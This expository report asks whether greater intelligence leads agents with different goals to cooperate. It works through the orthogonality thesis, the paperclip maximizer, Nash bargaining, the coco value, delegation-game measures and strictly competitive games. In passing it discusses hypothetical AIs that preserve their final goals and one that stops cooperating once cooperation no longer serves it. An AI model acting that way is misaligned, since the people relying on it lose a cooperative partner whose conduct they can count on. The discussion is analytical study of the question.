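# Does greater intelligence make agents with different goals cooperate?

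## The claim that intelligence leads to cooperation, and the terms it needs

Agents cooperate when they act on a joint plan that leaves each of them better off than it would otherwise be. The agents may be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long studied how cooperation arises among agents with different goals. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have added the question of whether agents become more cooperative as they become more intelligent, whatever their initial goals.

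The AI researcher Mark Waser thought that greater intelligence leads agents with different goals to cooperate. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2009), repeating an argument he had made in 2008, he called ethical action an "attractor" for systems that pursue goals, meaning a condition they tend to move toward and then stay in. He attributed human misconduct to "shortcomings in our own foresight and intelligence", so on this view a thief has miscalculated. In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010), he proposed machines with an unchanging "super-goal" that is "optimal for all", including the machines. Economists have made a related claim about people. VoxEU's *Why societies cooperate*, in which researchers describe their own experiments, calls intelligence "the primary condition for a socially cohesive, cooperative society", ahead of warm feelings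 and good norms.

The opposing thesis is that cooperation requires preferences that allow every party to gain, and that intelligence does not produce such preferences. An agent joins a plan if it prefers the plan to what it could get without the others, and even a very intelligent agent may have goals that give it no reason to deal with anyone. A commenter on *Intelligence vs. Wisdom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this with the paperclip maximizer, a machine in a common thought experiment whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The commenter wrote that if the machine can get its paperclips without compromising with other agents, it will, and "it's not being stupid in so doing".

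### Intelligence and what an agent wants

Much of the disagreement depends on what "intelligence" means. Here it means skill at choosing means to one's ends across many situations, whatever the ends are. A good taxi driver has a narrow version of this skill, which helps her find the quickest way to a casino as well as to a hospital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in the same way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he describes intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general.

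Waser proposed extending the definition of intelligence to cover "the ability and desire to live and work together in an inclusive community". Intelligent agents would then be cooperative by definition. But a machine that plans superbly and has no such desire could still exist, and people would still have to deal with it, whatever they called it. The claim that intelligence leads to cooperation is only interesting if intelligence and the wish to cooperate are separate things, and the first tends to bring about the second.

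A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose a woman works overtime to save money for a boat because she loves to sail. The overtime, the money and the boat are means, and sailing is her final goal if she would still want to do it when it led to nothing else. Intelligence changes what people want as means, since a more intelligent saver may skip the overtime and rent a boat. It is much less obvious whether intelligence changes final goals.

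Where final goals conflict or outcomes are uncertain, theorists describe an agent's wants with a utility function, which uses numbers to represent its preferences over outcomes and over gambles between them. For example, a commuter might like a seat on the train best, standing on it second, and missing it least. We can give the seat a value of 1 and missing the train a value of 0. To find the value of standing, we offer him a choice between standing for certain and a gamble that gives him the seat with probability *p* and otherwise makes him miss the train. If he is indifferent when *p* is 0.6, then standing has a utility of 0.6, and he will prefer it to an even gamble, which has a utility of 0.5. These numbers can't show whether he wants his seat more than the next passenger wants hers. A selfish person, a saint and a paperclip maximizer can all have utility functions. Few real agents are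 built around one, and the philosopher Stuart Armstrong lists neural networks and human beings among those that are not (Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*), but a utility function makes it possible to state exactly what an agent stands to gain.

### Three conclusions

Writers who expect intelligence to bring cooperation have drawn at least three different conclusions from it, often without separating them.

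The most modest version of the claim is that intelligent agents will act cooperatively. Each keeps its own final goal and works with the others because doing so serves that goal. For example, a chess club and a choir might rent a hall together without either coming to care about the other's pastime. Such cooperation lasts as long as it serves the agents' goals. Armstrong expects most intelligent agents to find the ability to cooperate useful, but adds in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once that no longer served its purpose.

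A stronger conclusion is that the agents will agree on a compromise goal, a weighted combination of their individual goals, and pursue it together. Suppose two partners are choosing a holiday. On a scale that both accept, the sea is worth 10 to her and 2 to him, the mountains are worth 2 to her and 10 to him, and a lake is worth 7 to each. If their wishes get equal weight, the lake scores highest, with 7 against 6 for the sea or the mountains. If her wishes get a weight of 0.8 and his 0.2, the sea scores highest, with 8.4. So even after they agree to compromise, somebody still has to set the weights, and a partner who would be content to travel alone is in a good position to ask for a larger weight.

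The strongest claim is that all sufficiently intelligent agents will acquire the same final goal, whatever they first wanted. This report calls that hypothetical goal a shared overgoal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) defend the related idea that artificial general intelligences (AGIs, machines with broad abilities that match or exceed a person's) might alter their own utility functions to bargain better, and that under strong competition they might end up with nearly the same one. The essay *Morality as Cooperation Part I* considers a moral version of the question, whether human morality is a quirk of primate evolution or rests on universal values that an AGI might share.

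A shared overgoal must be a goal about the state of the world that ranks outcomes in the same order for everyone who holds it. Two candidates for mayor can both say "I want to win" without sharing a goal in this sense, because each wants a different person to become mayor.

The conclusions imply different behaviour once helping another agent no longer benefits the helper. An agent that cooperates for its own ends will stop. An agent bound to a compromise goal will continue if the agreement holds, and an agent that has come to share the other's final goal has no reason to stop. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, another LessWrong post, shows how easily a writer can slip from one conclusion to another. It contains the resolution "I want what I want", followed by a decision to be ethical in order to obtain assistance and prevent interference, which is cooperation for one's own ends. It also contains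 an instruction to advance everybody's goals equally with one's own. Following that instruction would mean helping a stranger who could never return the favour, which somebody who held only the resolution might well not do.

### Fallbacks and gains

Whether cooperation benefits an agent depends on its fallback, which is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. Bargaining theorists call the set of fallbacks the disagreement point. An agent's gain from cooperation is how much better it does under a joint plan than at its fallback, judged by its own preferences.

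Two neighbours each spend $10 a day driving separately to the same office. This is their fallback if they don't agree to share a car. If they share, they would split the car's $10 daily running cost, but the driver would have to make a detour that she would pay $2 a day to avoid. If money and the detour are all that matter to them, sharing costs the driver $7 and the passenger $5, so the driver gains $3 a day and the passenger gains $5. Economists call this a Pareto improvement because it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. When no further Pareto improvement is possible, the parties have reached the Pareto frontier.

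If the passenger's employer now gives him a free bus pass, and he likes the bus as much as the car, his fallback costs him nothing. The driver still saves no money by carrying him unless he pays her, and he has no reason to pay. Sharing would cost the pair $12, including the detour, compared with $10 if they travel separately, so no way of dividing the bill leaves both better off. The gain from sharing disappeared because his fallback improved, even though neither neighbour became less intelligent or less friendly and their tastes stayed the same.

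Even direct competitors can sometimes both gain from cooperating. Self-Aware Systems' *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), slides for a talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, gives the example of a gazelle and its predator. They compete over the gazelle's meat, but both do better by avoiding a chase that would end without a catch. The slides also list three sources of cooperation: situations where both sides win, situations where both can avoid a loss, and compassion, where one party cares about the other.

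### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The parties may fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, two strangers agree to swap goods by post, and each can send either the goods (cooperate) or an empty box (defect). The numbers are utilities, with the first player's given first.

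| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player sends the goods, the first gets 5 by sending an empty box and 3 by sending the goods. If the second sends an empty box, the first gets 1 by sending an empty box and 0 by sending the goods. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the second player. So both defect and get 1 each. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, giving each of them 3, but two players who reason correctly will miss it as long as they play only once, cannot bind themselves to cooperate, and treat the other's choice as unaffected by their own.

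If the players cared about each other, they would cooperate because their goals had changed, even if they reasoned no better than before. Suppose each player valued the other's payoff as much as its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating would be worth 6 and defecting 5. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 5 and defecting 2. Cooperation would be the better choice in both cases, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

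The table also shows that whether a player gains from cooperation depends on its fallback. Both players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. But if the first player could take the other's goods for nothing, its fallback would be 5, and it would lose 2 by moving to mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known argument against expecting intelligence to shape what agents want. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so a machine of superhuman ability might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular beach. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal", meaning at right angles, because he pictures them as two axes on a graph.

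The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more does not by itself give an agent new final goals. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, though. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still plan brilliantly, which is all "intelligence" means here.

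Bostrom answers the moral realist in a similar way. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might be excellent at means-ends reasoning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This is probably the least comfortable part of his argument, because a realist can reply that finding out facts is a large part of what intelligence is for, and that a mind able to work out physics but permanently unable to grasp ethics would need explaining. But Bostrom's argument only requires that such a mind be possible.

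Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis because, he says, it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal so complicated that it takes twenty years to consult would cripple any agent that had it. He sets such cases aside and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He begins from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward its designer specifies. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine an agent with comparable powers trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If that agent could succeed, the machine is possible.

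The argument depends heavily on the "if", which Armstrong supports by asking what a critic would have to believe. The critic must hold that there is some goal for which a strongly motivated human society could never build an efficient machine, even with a million years and vast resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one either. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. For machines at the human level, he also points to the range of human motives, from saints to serial killers. If a single person has ever had a goal, a machine could presumably have it too. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely, not to have proved it, for machines that people could actually build.

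That is a good case that intelligent agents can have very different final goals. It is a strong objection to the strict form of the shared overgoal, which holds that every sufficiently intelligent agent must end up wanting the same thing. It is a weaker objection to the idea that ethics is an attractor. Armstrong cites Waser as an opponent, but he also says that he is discussing which agents can exist and not how an agent's goals change over time, and an attractor is a claim about change. In *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), a sympathetic reading of Waser, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the idea as the claim that a society with the right characteristics that almost has ethics will eventually evolve it. Someone could believe this and still accept that a solitary, brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. Goertzel expected the tendency to hold only among agents of roughly equal capability.

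The orthogonality thesis also allows an agent to change its own goals on purpose. Bostrom expects that agents will usually protect their final goals, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. He makes an exception for an agent that misses good deals because nobody believes its promises. Such an agent may have reason to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Miller and his co-authors, however, think such self-modification conflicts with the thesis, because how an agent rewrites its goals would depend on its intelligence.

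The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle whether the modest conclusion, that intelligent agents will act cooperatively, is true. Suppose one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only postage stamps. If the first has a warehouse of paper and the second has a warehouse of wire, they have good reason to trade. If both need the same plot of land and one of them can take it, they may have no reason to trade. The thesis is equally true in both cases. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes a related point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* about the frightening predictions that people often derive from the thesis. Sharadin grants that intelligent agents could have any goals, but argues that these predictions still need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

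The thesis specifies only that agents have different goals, while research on cooperation mostly examines how those goals affect one another. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, take the agents' basic preferences as given and hold that cooperation is impossible only where interests are purely opposed, so that whatever is better for one party is worse for the other. Whether agents want different things is a poor guide to whether their interests are opposed. A cook who needs egg whites for meringue and a cook who needs yolks for custard can share a dozen eggs and both get all they want, whereas two cooks making meringue have to divide the whites.

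## When cooperation benefits every party

A cook who needs egg whites and a cook who needs yolks both gain from pooling their eggs. If each has six eggs, pooling gives the first cook twelve whites and the second twelve yolks, instead of six each.

The general condition compares each agent's utility under a joint plan with its utility at its fallback. Write *d*ᵢ for the utility that agent *i* gets at its fallback, and *u*ᵢ(*x*) for the utility it gets from a joint plan *x*. Cooperation can benefit every party if the agents have at least one feasible plan *x* for which

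*u*ᵢ(*x*) > *d*ᵢ for every agent *i*.

A plan is feasible if the agents could carry it out together. Whether a feasible plan benefits every agent depends only on how each agent's outcome compares with what that agent would get otherwise, so nobody has to decide whether one agent's pleasure is greater than another's. Agents may not cooperate even when a plan would benefit them all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would be better off if they both cooperated, but they still defect.

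An agent that neither gains nor loses by cooperating is a borderline case. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) studies two-player games in which one player can sometimes secure its best outcome without help. An "agnostic" player ignores what the other wants, while a "cooperative" player helps the other whenever it can still get its own best result. For example, a player who only wants a robot to reach the kitchen could send it through the living room to please the other player. The detour leaves the first player no better or worse off, so whether it helps depends on its attitude to the other player, however well it plans.

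### Dividing a surplus

Suppose two agents can divide 10 units of utility in any way they like if they cooperate, and their fallbacks if they don't are 2 and 4 units. They need 6 units to match their fallbacks, so cooperating creates a surplus of 4. Both agents gain if each gets its fallback plus some of the surplus.

If the fallbacks are 5 and 5, the agents need all ten coins to match what they already have, so the surplus is zero. With fallbacks of 6 and 5, the surplus is −1, so any agreement would leave at least one of them worse off.

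When there is a surplus, the agents still have to divide it. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash described bargainers as people with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". His solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two gains. Suppose two agents can divide 10 coins if they agree, and otherwise get 2 and 4. The product is largest when the first agent gets 4 coins and the second gets 6, so each gains 2 and the product is 4. Dividing the coins 3 and 7, or 5 and 5, would give one agent a gain of 1 and the other a gain of 3, for a product of 3.

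Nash's rule gives the same answer whatever units we use for each agent's utility. If we multiplied the first agent's utilities by ten, every product would be ten times as large, and the same division would still have the largest product. A rule of equal gains lacks this property because it needs a common scale for comparing the agents' gains.

### Lotteries and side payments

Whether any plan benefits everyone can depend on the kinds of agreement that the agents can make. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor chooses daily between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally. Their daily profits in dollars, with the first vendor's given first, are:

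| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First vendor at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach wherever the other goes, so without an agreement both go there, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. They could earn more in total by separating, but the second vendor's profit would fall to $80 if he moved to the airport, and the first's would fall to $240 if she moved. So no fixed choice of places would leave both better off than having no agreement.

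The vendors can solve the problem by tossing a coin each morning to decide who gets the beach. They then average $420 and $140 a day, and both gain. This is also Nash's solution. An "egalitarian" rule, which maximizes the smaller of the two gains, would give the first vendor the beach on only a third of days. They would then average $360 and $160, a gain of $60 each. The first vendor prefers the fair coin and the second prefers the egalitarian rule, so they could agree that there is a gain and still disagree about how to divide it. They also need a binding agreement, because when the second vendor loses the toss, he could make $20 more by going to the beach instead of the airport.

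If the vendors can pay each other, they can do better still. The first vendor takes the beach every day, earns $600 and pays the second $160. They end up with $440 and $240, which is $140 more for each than they would get at the fallback.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai calculate this last division with what they call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They split a two-player game into a part in which the players have a common interest and a part in which they compete. If *A* and *B* are the tables of the two players' payoffs, then

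(*A*, *B*) = ((*A* + *B*)/2, (*A* + *B*)/2) + ((*A* − *B*)/2, (*B* − *A*)/2).

The first term gives both players the average of their payoffs, so they agree about which outcome is best. The second gives one player half the difference between the payoffs and the other player the negative of that amount, so whatever one gains the other loses. A player's coco value is the highest payoff in the common-interest part plus the minimax value of the competitive part, which is the most the player can guarantee itself there, whatever the opponent does.

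Here is the calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Choices | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The highest common-interest payoff is 3. In the competitive part, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and when both defect each gets 0. So the coco value is 3 + 0 = 3 for each player, which they can get by cooperating, without either paying the other. In the vendors' game, the common-interest part is worth $340 to each vendor, and the competitive part is worth $100 to the first and −$100 to the second, so their coco values are $440 and $240.

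In general, the players can only reach the coco value if they can make side payments. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, a longer paper from the same year, Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one player can either decline to act, leaving both with nothing, or make a sacrifice that costs her $1 and brings the other player $3. Without payments, she has no reason to make the sacrifice. If he pays her $2, each ends up $1 better off, which is the coco value. The payment must be in something for which both players value each additional unit the same, as people roughly do with small sums of money.

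The theory also assumes binding agreements and players who care only about their average payoff. It covers only two players, because the minimax value is defined only for two. Kalai and Kalai support the theory within those limits by proving that its rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that giving a player an extra option never lowers that player's value. They also show that several older theories of bargaining and arbitration, including Nash's, give the same answer when side payments are possible.

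In another of their examples, the vendors can earn more together when one of them knows the weather. They now make $1 and $2 per hot dog, and beach customers come only on sunny days, which are half of all days. If neither vendor knows the weather in advance, the coco value is $95 for the first and $145 for the second. If the first vendor knows it, the values are $115 and $145, so she receives all of the additional $20. The calculation assumes that she shares what she knows honestly.

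However, the coco value does not show whether both players gain compared with being left alone. Suppose a man can leave his neighbour in peace, which gives both of them 0, or break her window, which costs him 1 and her 5. The best common-interest payoff is 0, but the competitive part is worth 2 to him, so the coco value is 2 for him and −2 for her. She pays him 2 to do nothing, which leaves her 2 worse off than if he had simply ignored her. This happens because the theory lets players commit to threats, even ones that would be costly to carry out, and these threats determine what each player would get without a deal.

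### Bets and insurance

*When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (Doldi, Frittelli and Maggis, 2026) proves a condition for mutual gain among investors. Each investor's fallback is the best they can do in the markets open to them. The investors can then agree to pay each other sums that depend on what happens. They all like money, but an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer.

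In the simplest case, the investors have fixed wealth and no markets to trade in. For each exchange, they add up what each investor expects to receive, using that investor's own probabilities. They can find an exchange that everyone prefers to none if and only if some exchange open to them has a total above zero.

Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%, and her neighbour thinks it is 60%. They consider a bet in which he pays her $1 if it rains and she pays him $1 if it stays dry. By her probabilities she expects to gain 80 cents, and by his he expects to lose 20 cents. The total is a gain of 60 cents, which they can split evenly if she pays him 50 cents in advance, so that each expects to gain 30 cents. They may both dislike risk too much to bet a whole dollar, but if the stakes are small enough, the expected gain outweighs the risk. The theorem therefore depends here only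 on their beliefs, not on their utility functions.

If the neighbours agreed about the weather, their expected gains from any exchange would add up to zero, so it could not benefit both. Greater intelligence may therefore sometimes remove a reason to cooperate, because agents who reason well from the same evidence may come to hold the same beliefs and have nothing to bet on. Even when the neighbours disagree, each expects to gain only according to their own beliefs, which can't both be right, since the chance of rain can't be both 90% and 60%.

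People who agree on how likely each outcome is can still benefit from insurance. A farmer whose crop fails in a drought values an extra dollar most in a dry summer, while a beach hotelier values it most in a wet one. Both can gain if the hotelier agrees to pay the farmer in a dry summer and the farmer agrees to pay the hotelier in a wet one. The general theorem covers such cases by replacing each investor's beliefs with personal prices, which reflect how much an extra dollar is worth to that investor in each circumstance. Doldi and his co-authors expect some exchange to benefit everyone unless the investors' preferences line up in a special way.

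They also identify a case in which no exchange between the investors benefits them all. In the version of the model where trading happens at separate dates, this is true when each investor's own market already offers a contract for every contingency and the group cannot make a riskless profit by combining its trades. For example, the farmer does not need to trade with the hotelier if she can already buy any insurance she wants.

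### Measuring alignment and capability

A group can do badly because its members want different things or because they are bad at getting what they want. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, measure these causes separately. They consider people, called principals, who each hand their decisions to a machine, called an agent. They define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

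- Individual alignment is how closely a machine's preferences match those of its own principal.
- Individual capability is how close a machine comes to the best reply to what the others are doing.
- Collective alignment is how closely the machines' preferences match one another.
- Collective capability is how well the machines avoid the losses that come from each pursuing its own interest.

In the main example from Sourbut and his co-authors, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. They therefore get 3 each if they share the motorway, nothing if they share the beach road, and 6 and 2 if they take different roads. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two capable drivers who choose independently both take it and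 average 3. They could average 4, the best achievable result, by taking different roads. If each could have the motorway to itself at the same time, the average would be 6. The researchers call this the ideal welfare, and no pair of routes achieves it.

Capability determines how close the cars get to an average of 4. When the other car is on the motorway, a car can get 3 by joining it or 2 by taking the beach road. A car that chooses at random averages 2.5, halfway between its worst and best results, so its individual capability is 0.5. If both cars choose their own routes perfectly but have no collective capability, their average may be as low as 3. With a collective capability of 0.5 they average at least 3.5, and with a collective capability of 1 they average 4. They cannot both get 6, even with perfect capability, because each wants the same road to itself.

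The average payoff can be high even when one agent loses. When the cars separate, one of them gets 2, less than the 3 it would have got on a shared motorway, so it would refuse to accept this permanently. If they take turns, each averages 4 and both gain. Anyone who uses these measures to judge cooperation therefore has to check how the agents share the total.

To calculate collective alignment, Sourbut and his colleagues put the agents' utilities on a common scale and compare each agent with an imaginary one that wants only the welfare of the whole group. In a worked version of the example, they subtract 3 from each car's payoffs and divide by 3, so that the payoffs range from −1 to 1. If the first car has the motorway to itself, it scores 1 and the second car scores −1/3, for an average of 1/3. The first car's score is 2/3 away from that average, which is the largest distance for either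 car in any outcome. Collective alignment is 1 minus this distance, or 1/3. Agents with identical preferences would score 1, and players in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is always the other's loss, would score 0.

Two mathematical limits connect the measures to welfare. The first limits how far the principals can fall short of the best they could achieve. It adds up the losses from machines whose goals differ from their principals', from individual mistakes and from poor collective capability, with a correction for machines that give the principals the wrong relative weights. If every agent acts for itself, only the losses from mistakes and poor collective capability remain. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since collective capability is defined using the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieve.

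The second limit concerns the gap between the best achievable welfare and the ideal:

ideal welfare − best achievable welfare ≤ *K* × (average strength of the agents' preferences) × (1 − collective alignment).

*K* is a constant that depends on how we measure distance. In the worked example, *K* is 1 and each car's preferences have a strength of 3, so the limit is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gap between 4 and 6. Capability doesn't appear in the formula. But the formula gives only the largest possible gap, and agents with different preferences may have no gap at all, as with the two cooks and their eggs.

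Similar preferences do not guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and his co-authors construct games in which collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1 and each agent responds optimally to the other, but the only stable outcome comes close to the worst possible welfare. The agents lack collective capability, because they choose separately and miss an outcome that would be much better for both.

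Sourbut and his colleagues require any good measures of alignment and capability to be independent of each other, and they prove that theirs are. Alignment depends on the payoffs of a game and capability on how the agents play it, so either can change while the other stays fixed. This doesn't show that intelligence and preferences are unrelated in real agents. More capable agents might still tend to have more compatible preferences, just as tall patients might tend to be heavier even though a doctor can record height and weight separately.

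The experiments used randomly generated games, the simplest with about ten outcomes each. The researchers held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, with 25 new games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to coordination being easy in small games. The overall pattern was the same in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the mathematical limits became less precise. No AI system played the games, and the researchers chose the scores first, then built games and selected outcomes to match them, so the results are mostly a check on the mathematics.

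In a second set of experiments, the researchers tried to estimate the four measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. An observer who has only seen a pair of agents play badly may not be able to tell how well they could have done.

### How often arbitrary preferences allow mutual gain

If two agents have arbitrary preferences, how likely is it that some change would benefit them both? Suppose each agent ranks 100 possible outcomes from best to worst, without ties. The rankings are random and independent of each other. We pick one outcome at random as the status quo, and it stays unless both agents agree to change it.

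The agents have no way to improve on the status quo together if it is already on the Pareto frontier. If the first agent ranks it *k*-th, there are *k* − 1 outcomes that this agent likes better. The status quo is on the frontier only if the second agent likes it more than all of those. With a random ranking, each of these *k* outcomes is equally likely to be the second agent's favourite among them, so the probability is 1/*k*. Averaging over all 100 possible values of *k* gives

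(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)/100 = H(100)/100 ≈ 0.052,

where H(100) is the name for the sum in brackets, about 5.19. So a random status quo is on the frontier only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases the agents can find a change that both prefer, and usually they have many to choose from. Each alternative has a one in four chance of suiting both agents better, so on average about 25 of the other 99 outcomes do.

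There is a good argument that agents don't need similar goals to cooperate. A random status quo is usually mediocre for both agents, and when their goals are unrelated, many outcomes that would please one would also please the other.

The result changes if one agent has already had its way. If the first agent has imposed its favourite outcome, any change would make it worse off, and no change can benefit both. More generally, the chance that some change benefits both is 1 − 1/*k*:

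| First agent's rank for the status quo | Chance that some change benefits both |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0% |
| 2nd | 50% |
| 5th | 80% |
| 10th | 90% |
| 50th | 98% |

The prospects for cooperation worsen even if an agent has only brought about one of its ten best outcomes, not necessarily its favourite. If each of the ten is equally likely, the chance that the status quo is on the frontier rises from 5% to 29%.

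Agreement is also harder with more agents when everyone must gain. With three agents, the chance that some change benefits all of them is about 86%. With ten, each of the 99 alternatives has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of benefiting them all, so the chance that at least one does is below 10%. Lotteries and side payments would improve these odds, as they did for the vendors.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rankings are independent. If the two agents ranked the outcomes in opposite orders, all 100 would be on the frontier and no change could benefit both. If they ranked them identically, only their shared favourite would be on the frontier. Real agents' preferences may lie anywhere between these extremes.

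Agents with unrelated final goals can still rank outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose one agent wants paperclips, another wants postage stamps, and both need land and energy. Each will tend to give its highest ranking to outcomes in which it controls most of the land and energy, and the other will tend to rank those outcomes near the bottom.

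## Preferences that leave nothing to gain from cooperating

Two chess players who care only about winning have nothing to gain from cooperating, however well they play, because any plan that raises one player's chance of winning lowers the other's.

### Exact opposition

Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive if every change of strategies that raises either player's expected payoff lowers the other's. This includes changes to mixed strategies, in which a player chooses between moves at random. Every outcome of such a game lies on the Pareto frontier, so no agreement can leave both players better off than they would be without it.

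Zero-sum games clearly fit this definition, but theorists disagreed about whether any other games do. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that every strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game with the payoffs on a different scale. If the first player's payoff in some outcome is *a*, the second player's payoff is

−(λ*a* + μ),

where λ is a positive number, μ is any number, and both are the same for every outcome. For example, if λ is 2 and μ is −10, the second player gets 10 − 2*a*:

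| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses top | 4, 2 | 1, 8 |
| First player chooses bottom | 0, 10 | 3, 4 |

The payoffs in the bottom-left cell add up to 10, the highest total in the table, but that cell is the first player's worst outcome. Subtracting 10 from each of the second player's payoffs and halving the result doesn't change what the second player prefers, and it makes the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. The players could share the larger total only if they could pay each other in something they both valued, but that would be a different game with more outcomes.

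One of the two proofs from Adler and his co-authors starts by rescaling the first player's payoffs and the second player's losses so that each table runs from 0 to 1. The two tables must have their highest values in the same cells, and their lowest values too, or some change of strategy would benefit both players. If the tables differ anywhere else, there is a cell where they differ most. The players can mix the strategies that lead to the first player's best and worst cells so that the first player expects exactly the payoff in that cell. Because the game is strictly competitive, the second player must then expect the same loss as in that cell. The average difference between the tables across the mixture therefore equals the largest difference. But the mixture includes the first player's best cell, where the difference is zero, so the average has to be smaller. This contradiction means the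 tables must be identical.

Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the theorem to games with infinitely many strategies. They also warn that players with opposed preferences over definite outcomes may not have opposed preferences over gambles. Suppose a woman rates a thriller 10, a comedy 4 and a musical 0, while her friend rates the musical 10, the comedy 4 and the thriller 0. They rank the films in opposite orders, but both would prefer a coin toss between the thriller and the musical to the comedy, because the toss gives each an expected rating of 5.

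Exact opposition is therefore a demanding condition. If two agents rank ten outcomes at random, the chance that their rankings are exactly opposite is 1 in 3,628,800, and their utilities must also match in the way the theorem requires. A single outcome that both would hate is enough to rule out exact opposition. For example, two chess players each want to win, but both would rather finish the game than have the building burn down.

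Agents can have nothing to gain from cooperating even when their interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose a woman won't sell her piano for less than $2,000 and her neighbour won't pay more than $1,500. No sale can benefit both of them, although they could cooperate to stop a burst pipe from flooding their flats, which they would both hate. Dafoe and his colleagues' claim that only purely opposed interests rule out cooperation therefore needs a qualification. When agents' interests are not purely opposed, there is at least one possible outcome that both could improve on, but it may not be the outcome they would get without an agreement.

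With more than two agents, some of them can gain by cooperating even when the whole group cannot. Brandt, Fischer and Shoham's *On Strictly Competitive Multi-Player Games* studies ranking games, in which each player's payoff depends only on its place in a ranking, as in many parlour games. Suppose three equally good card players compete for a $90 prize, so each can expect $30. No agreement can give all three more than that. But if two secretly help each other and always win, they can split the prize for $45 each.

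### Caring about relative standing

Some agents care about how much they have compared with someone else. In a simple model, each agent values its own share minus *k* times the other's. An agent with a *k* of zero is selfish and ignores what the other gets. One with a *k* of 0.5 would give up to 50 cents to stop the other from getting a dollar.

Suppose two such agents can produce $12 together and nothing apart. If the first gets a fraction *s* of the money, it gains only if *s* is greater than *k*₁(1 − *s*), or

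*s* > *k*₁/(1 + *k*₁).

The second agent gains only if 1 − *s* is greater than *k*₂*s*, or

*s* < 1/(1 + *k*₂).

Some value of *s* satisfies both conditions only if *k*₁*k*₂ < 1. So the $12 can benefit both agents only when the product of their *k* values is less than 1. When both have the same *k*, the results are:

| *k* for both agents | Share each needs to exceed | Value to each of a $6 share |
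|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one third ($4) | 3 |
| 1 | one half ($6) | 0 |
| 2 | two thirds ($8) | −6 |

When *k* is 0.5, any division that gives each agent between one third and two thirds benefits both. When *k* is 1, each needs more than half to benefit, which is impossible for both at once, and an even split is worth no more to them than producing nothing. When *k* is 2, each needs more than two thirds, and both would rather produce nothing than split the $12 equally.

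The agents would have the same problem whatever the size of the surplus, even if it were $12 million. Better planning wouldn't help either, because they already know how to produce the money and each objects to the other having it.

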